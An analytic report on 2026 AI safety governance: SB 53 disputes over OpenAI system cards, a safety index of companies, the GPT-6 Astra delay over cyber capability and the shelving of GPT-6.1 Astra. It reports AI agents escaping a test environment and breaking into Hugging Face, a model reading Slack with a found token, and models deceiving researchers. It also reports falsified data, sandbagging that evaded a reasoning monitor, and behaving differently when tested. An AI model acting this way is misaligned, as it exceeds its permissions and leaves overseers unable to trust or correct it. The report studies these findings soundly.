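In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, published on 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported a new accusation from the Midas Project. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and, after test results delayed it, GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards assigned a tier in any category. They rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said companies could choose their own rules, but the law then required them to follow those rules.

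OpenAI repeated that it was confident in its compliance and said that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said the new framework shows how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

How serious the omission is depends on the category:

- For cyber offence, readers can work out the tier themselves. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", and the description of Tier 3 is almost the same as that threshold.
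- For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 describes meaningful help to novices in making known threats, which is close to a "High" rating.
- For harmful manipulation, OpenAI never defined any tiers. It considers its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after launch works better than testing before it, so it had no tier to assign.
- For loss of control, the Preparedness Framework has no matching category, although its ratings for AI self-improvement cover part of the same ground.

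The complaint is therefore strongest on loss of control. OpenAI wrote in May that it "currently" estimates how likely and how severe harm from loss of control would be. SB 53 requires companies to summarise the results of assessments they carry out under their framework. Either OpenAI made an estimate for GPT-6 Astra and left it out of the card, or it was not making the estimates it had described. Its best defence is that in May it promised "details of these assessments" at launch, not a tier for each model, and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI has not made that argument in its published replies.

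OpenAI didn't say whether it placed GPT-6 Astra in Tier 1 or Tier 2, and its findings come close to the line between them. A Tier 1 model deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations, while a Tier 2 model can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning, and does complex work about as well as a human expert. In a safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, though mostly when testers instructed them to. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to violate security and safety restrictions.

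But publishing the tier would not have stopped the launch by itself. The tier tables contain only descriptions and examples, although Forlini writes that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable itself, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group. Leaving out the tier mainly makes it harder for outsiders to check that judgement.

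### What the state did

The steps California has announced against OpenAI concern a different matter, the company's handling of models during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. At the end of September his office announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

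Bonta sued OpenAI in November. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. Because the office won't discuss possible investigations, its silence on the system cards doesn't mean it has cleared them.

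A government did take a model off the market that year, but under a different law. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, and the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days under export controls, citing national security.

### Reports from other companies, and how they compare

The three leading developers now normally publish reports at or near launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, OpenAI published cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5.5. xAI has a weaker record. If Grok 4.5 shipped without a card, as Forkast reported, and was above the size limit, the company probably broke California's deadline. The card it did publish may not have fixed the problem, because a report written mainly for customers doesn't necessarily summarize catastrophic risk.

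The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies in July 2026. It collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company from A+ to F in each area, deciding individually how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The risk assessment area covers dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, trials with people, and testing by outsiders before launch.

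| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI narrowly came first in risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and varied outside testing. The three leaders scored higher for sharing information than for risk assessment, which fits a year in which publication improved faster than the rules behind it. Mistral, the only European company in the table, came last, which is awkward for the EU.

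The grades depend on the judgement of seven reviewers, at least one of whom is connected to the disputes. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53 when it was called Encode Justice, and whose general counsel criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. One reviewer has a limited effect on the average, and OpenAI still finished second. The cut-off date matters more, because the evidence predates GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.5.

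The index also doesn't grade whether a company had its test results before it decided to launch. A company could earn a C+ for thorough tests even if its executives didn't wait for them. The reviewers' recommendations come closer to addressing this. They asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. They found no procedure at xAI for how crossing a threshold would affect the decision to deploy.

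## August to November 2026: Test results delay GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its written policy for models that might have crossed a threshold. It had rated its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" in cybersecurity. On 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments of its next model, Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical", the highest rating on its scale. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), 27 days before it launched Astra.

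A model can reach "Critical" either by exploiting unknown flaws without human help or by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not yet say that Astra could do either. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

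| Date | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| End of testing | Main capability results by 1 September, with a new round of attacks on the safeguards still under way that day |
| Decision to launch | No date published, but OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September |
| Launch | 3 September, for selected organisations |
| Publication | Main finding on 7 August, system card on 3 September |

According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first released the model to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted cybersecurity users. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get access "in the coming days", so most customers could read the test results before they could use the model. Users of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had waited a month or more for equivalent results.

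On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it judged the safeguards good enough for release. It had most of its evidence by then, but it wrote in the same post that it was still "performing a new wave of red-teaming".

### What changed in four weeks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives much firmer evidence of Astra's abilities, with details of the expert-led tests behind its rating. The experts set Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

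In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the case for "Critical" rests mainly on OpenAI's own experts. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's result to settle for "High" and launch sooner.

The safeguards also became stronger, though it is hard to say by how much. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. To make the comparison fairer, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used to train Astra.

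The figure also compares two models, not Astra before and after the delay, so it doesn't show whether Astra would have refused 60% or 90% of the requests if OpenAI had launched it in early August.

Even at 91.5%, an attacker who tried ten jailbreak prompts would get at least one harmful answer 59% of the time, if each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working. However, the test covers only the model's own refusals. In the released product, separate monitors check conversations and can block an answer, and OpenAI can ban the account. Four private companies attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added protections against them.

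OpenAI also relied heavily on restricting access. With default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involve writing a working demonstration of an exploit. Daybreak Blue, a more permissive version for approved defenders, completed 92%. This difference probably matters more to an ordinary attacker than the refusal rate does.

### How much of the delay came from the tests

OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra, but it evidently had a schedule, because a spokesperson told reporters that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". In 2024 OpenAI had kept GPT-4o's launch date fixed and planned to fall back on an earlier version if the tests went badly. This time it delayed the launch instead, which gave it time to repair a serious problem.

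The tests were only one cause of the delay. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), the spokesperson said that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. The pause stopped certain training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks.

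The slowdown had also begun before the worrying result. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". So Astra would have been somewhat late even with a lower score. The work that OpenAI held back longest, until 28 August, included large training runs for future versions of Astra, and that delay is little evidence of when the first version could have been ready.

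The government may also have influenced the decision. Officials were still working out how to review models before release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had gone through its standard testing with the government, which asked for no changes. The Commerce Department had made Anthropic suspend a model in June, so OpenAI had good reason to avoid surprising officials. The government's influence is an inference from the timing, since OpenAI gave only safety and security reasons.

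Of the conditions for a gate, OpenAI best met the one on the order of events. It had the cyber results weeks before it launched, and it had defined "Critical" long before it tested Astra. Testing the final version mattered less than it had with o1, because a stronger version could not have received a higher rating. But OpenAI still had to test the safeguards in the form that users would get.

OpenAI was much vaguer about what would allow it to release Astra. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI had published no refusal rate or other score that would have blocked the release. Under the 2023 framework, it would have had to lower Astra's rating two levels, to "medium", before deploying it. This time OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Both relied on an internal report on the safeguards,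 which the card summarises. Nobody outside the company could have blocked the release.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. It also reported that OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra. The tests helped determine the launch's timing and protections, but OpenAI never presented them as deciding whether to release the model.

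### A gate before internal use

Launch tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during a test, with no customer involved. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. According to Forlini, the company did not learn of the attack for a week. OpenAI said that retrospective tests led it to believe that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which would mean that its customers were using a better-protected system than its researchers.

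OpenAI therefore added an earlier requirement. Before employees can use a model of Astra's class widely as a coding agent, it must now pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it respects restrictions and stays within its task. A period of restricted use follows. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all internal work in which an Astra model uses tools, and the monitors alert staff who can stop the work. It paused any work that did not meet these rules.

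Because of the cyber rating, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development. An agent that can break into well-defended systems may cause harm while its developer is still testing it, whereas a chatbot that can only answer questions does little harm until someone asks it a dangerous one. By launch day, thousands of copies of the agent may already have worked on the company's own computers for weeks.

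In its account of the new rule, OpenAI does not give a pass mark or name who can make an exception. The evaluation also can't protect against risks during testing, because testers have to run the model to find out how it behaves. OpenAI relies on isolated computers and monitoring at that stage.

One test in the card indicates what a check before internal use could measure. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the final step, while a program simulated the results of their actions. A monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret token in the settings and used it to read Slack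 messages without asking.

These rates are low, about 0.06% and 0.13%, but a company running a million such tasks would still see about 630 serious cases at Astra's rate. Astra also searched for credentials more often than its predecessor did.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had been planning an October launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The new version was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers.

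OpenAI said it was concerned about whether the model stayed within its scope and authorisation, and about how it reported back to users. Three of the experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision to halt the rollout, but two of them wanted more than a company's own judgement. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would stop a release when safety tests fell short. He also said that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope, and that such choices should not depend only on a voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for regulation led by governments, not AI companies.

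Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also pointed out that outsiders could not tell from the information OpenAI had released how likely the model was to cause harm.

This is better evidence than the Astra delay that test results can stop a launch. OpenAI reportedly had a launch month in mind but abandoned the launch after the bad result. However, the model failed tests of conduct, not of dangerous capabilities, so the case doesn't show that a high score in biology or hacking would have had the same effect. Astra's "Critical" score did not lead OpenAI to abandon its launch.

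Stopping this launch also did OpenAI relatively little harm. The company had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than a month and had released two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. Shelving an improved version set back its progress somewhat, but it kept its place in the market. A company with nothing else to sell would have faced a harder choice.

Outsiders know less about the model that failed than about the one that passed. California's law requires a safety report when a company deploys a model, so OpenAI did not have to publish the results that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It also had not published the standard that the model failed to meet. If companies reported cancelled launches as fully as completed ones, readers could learn what results count as failing.

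OpenAI launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published its system card on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it was shelving GPT-6.1. The dates in SecureBio's report show that OpenAI received at least the biology findings before the launch.

### Tests that come too late and tests that say too little

METR tested GPT-4o too late to delay its launch, a problem a company can fix by giving testers the model earlier. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch, but those tests had a different weakness.

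Apollo tested a near-final version of the model for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This drop may overstate the improvement, because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it thought it was being tested. It did so in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting.

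Apollo Research (2026) uses "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently in each. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", because of Astra's evaluation awareness and because Apollo had little time. It had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Transformer, which called the launch irresponsible, quoted Apollo's conclusion without the part about time. That part matters because more days would have helped a little, for example by letting Apollo build more realistic situations. OpenAI had delayed Astra for weeks, yet Apollo had only a fifth of the 15 days METR had with o3.

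More time alone would not have solved the rest of the problem, because passing the tests is weaker evidence of honesty if a deceptive model can recognise them and behave well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers see a 20% chance that a model would deceive people in real use, and that an honest model passes their tests 95% of the time. If a deceptive model passes only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of deception from 20% to about 1%. If a deceptive model usually recognises the tests, behaves well and passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 17%.

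A bad test result is more reliable than a good one, so the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were still worth running. If a model misbehaves even though it may suspect a test, its developer has good reason to stop. Some doubt remains, because the model may misbehave only when it thinks nothing is real. In simulated hacking tasks by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions, such as planting bad code in an open-source project, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the institute's findings as strong evidence of misalignment. The institute was more cautious, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and the institute could not yet tell how much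 this affected what Astra did.

OpenAI's best reply comes from the simulation of employees' coding tasks, which looked more like ordinary work. Astra showed awareness that it was being tested in 9.6% of those tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence of real improvement, though Astra may have noticed some tests without mentioning it in its reasoning.

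Critics were also suspicious of scores that fell to zero. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into planted decoy systems in 55.4% of the hardest cases, and Astra never did. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, said such sudden drops looked to him like "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI had trained away particular symptoms. OpenAI said it had not built training exercises to match this test. Six days after the launch, it added a warning to the card that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

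The same weakness could affect dangerous capability evaluations, since a model might hide what it can do. To check this, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

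Astra did this when instructed to, and OpenAI did not find it hiding its intentions when it knew only that someone was watching its reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra underperformed in its real tests. But Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring, said publicly that he was "very worried" that Astra was underperforming on safety work it disliked.

The "Critical" cyber rating isn't open to this doubt, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser. But OpenAI also judged that Astra fell below "Critical" in biology and below "High" in improving AI systems, and both findings are reliable only if the model tried during testing.

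At the launch event, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to "withhold scaling" if the company's ability to monitor its models fell below a certain level. That limit would apply during training, before any launch test. Transformer pointed out that he did not specify the level, and Astra was already harder to monitor than the model before it.
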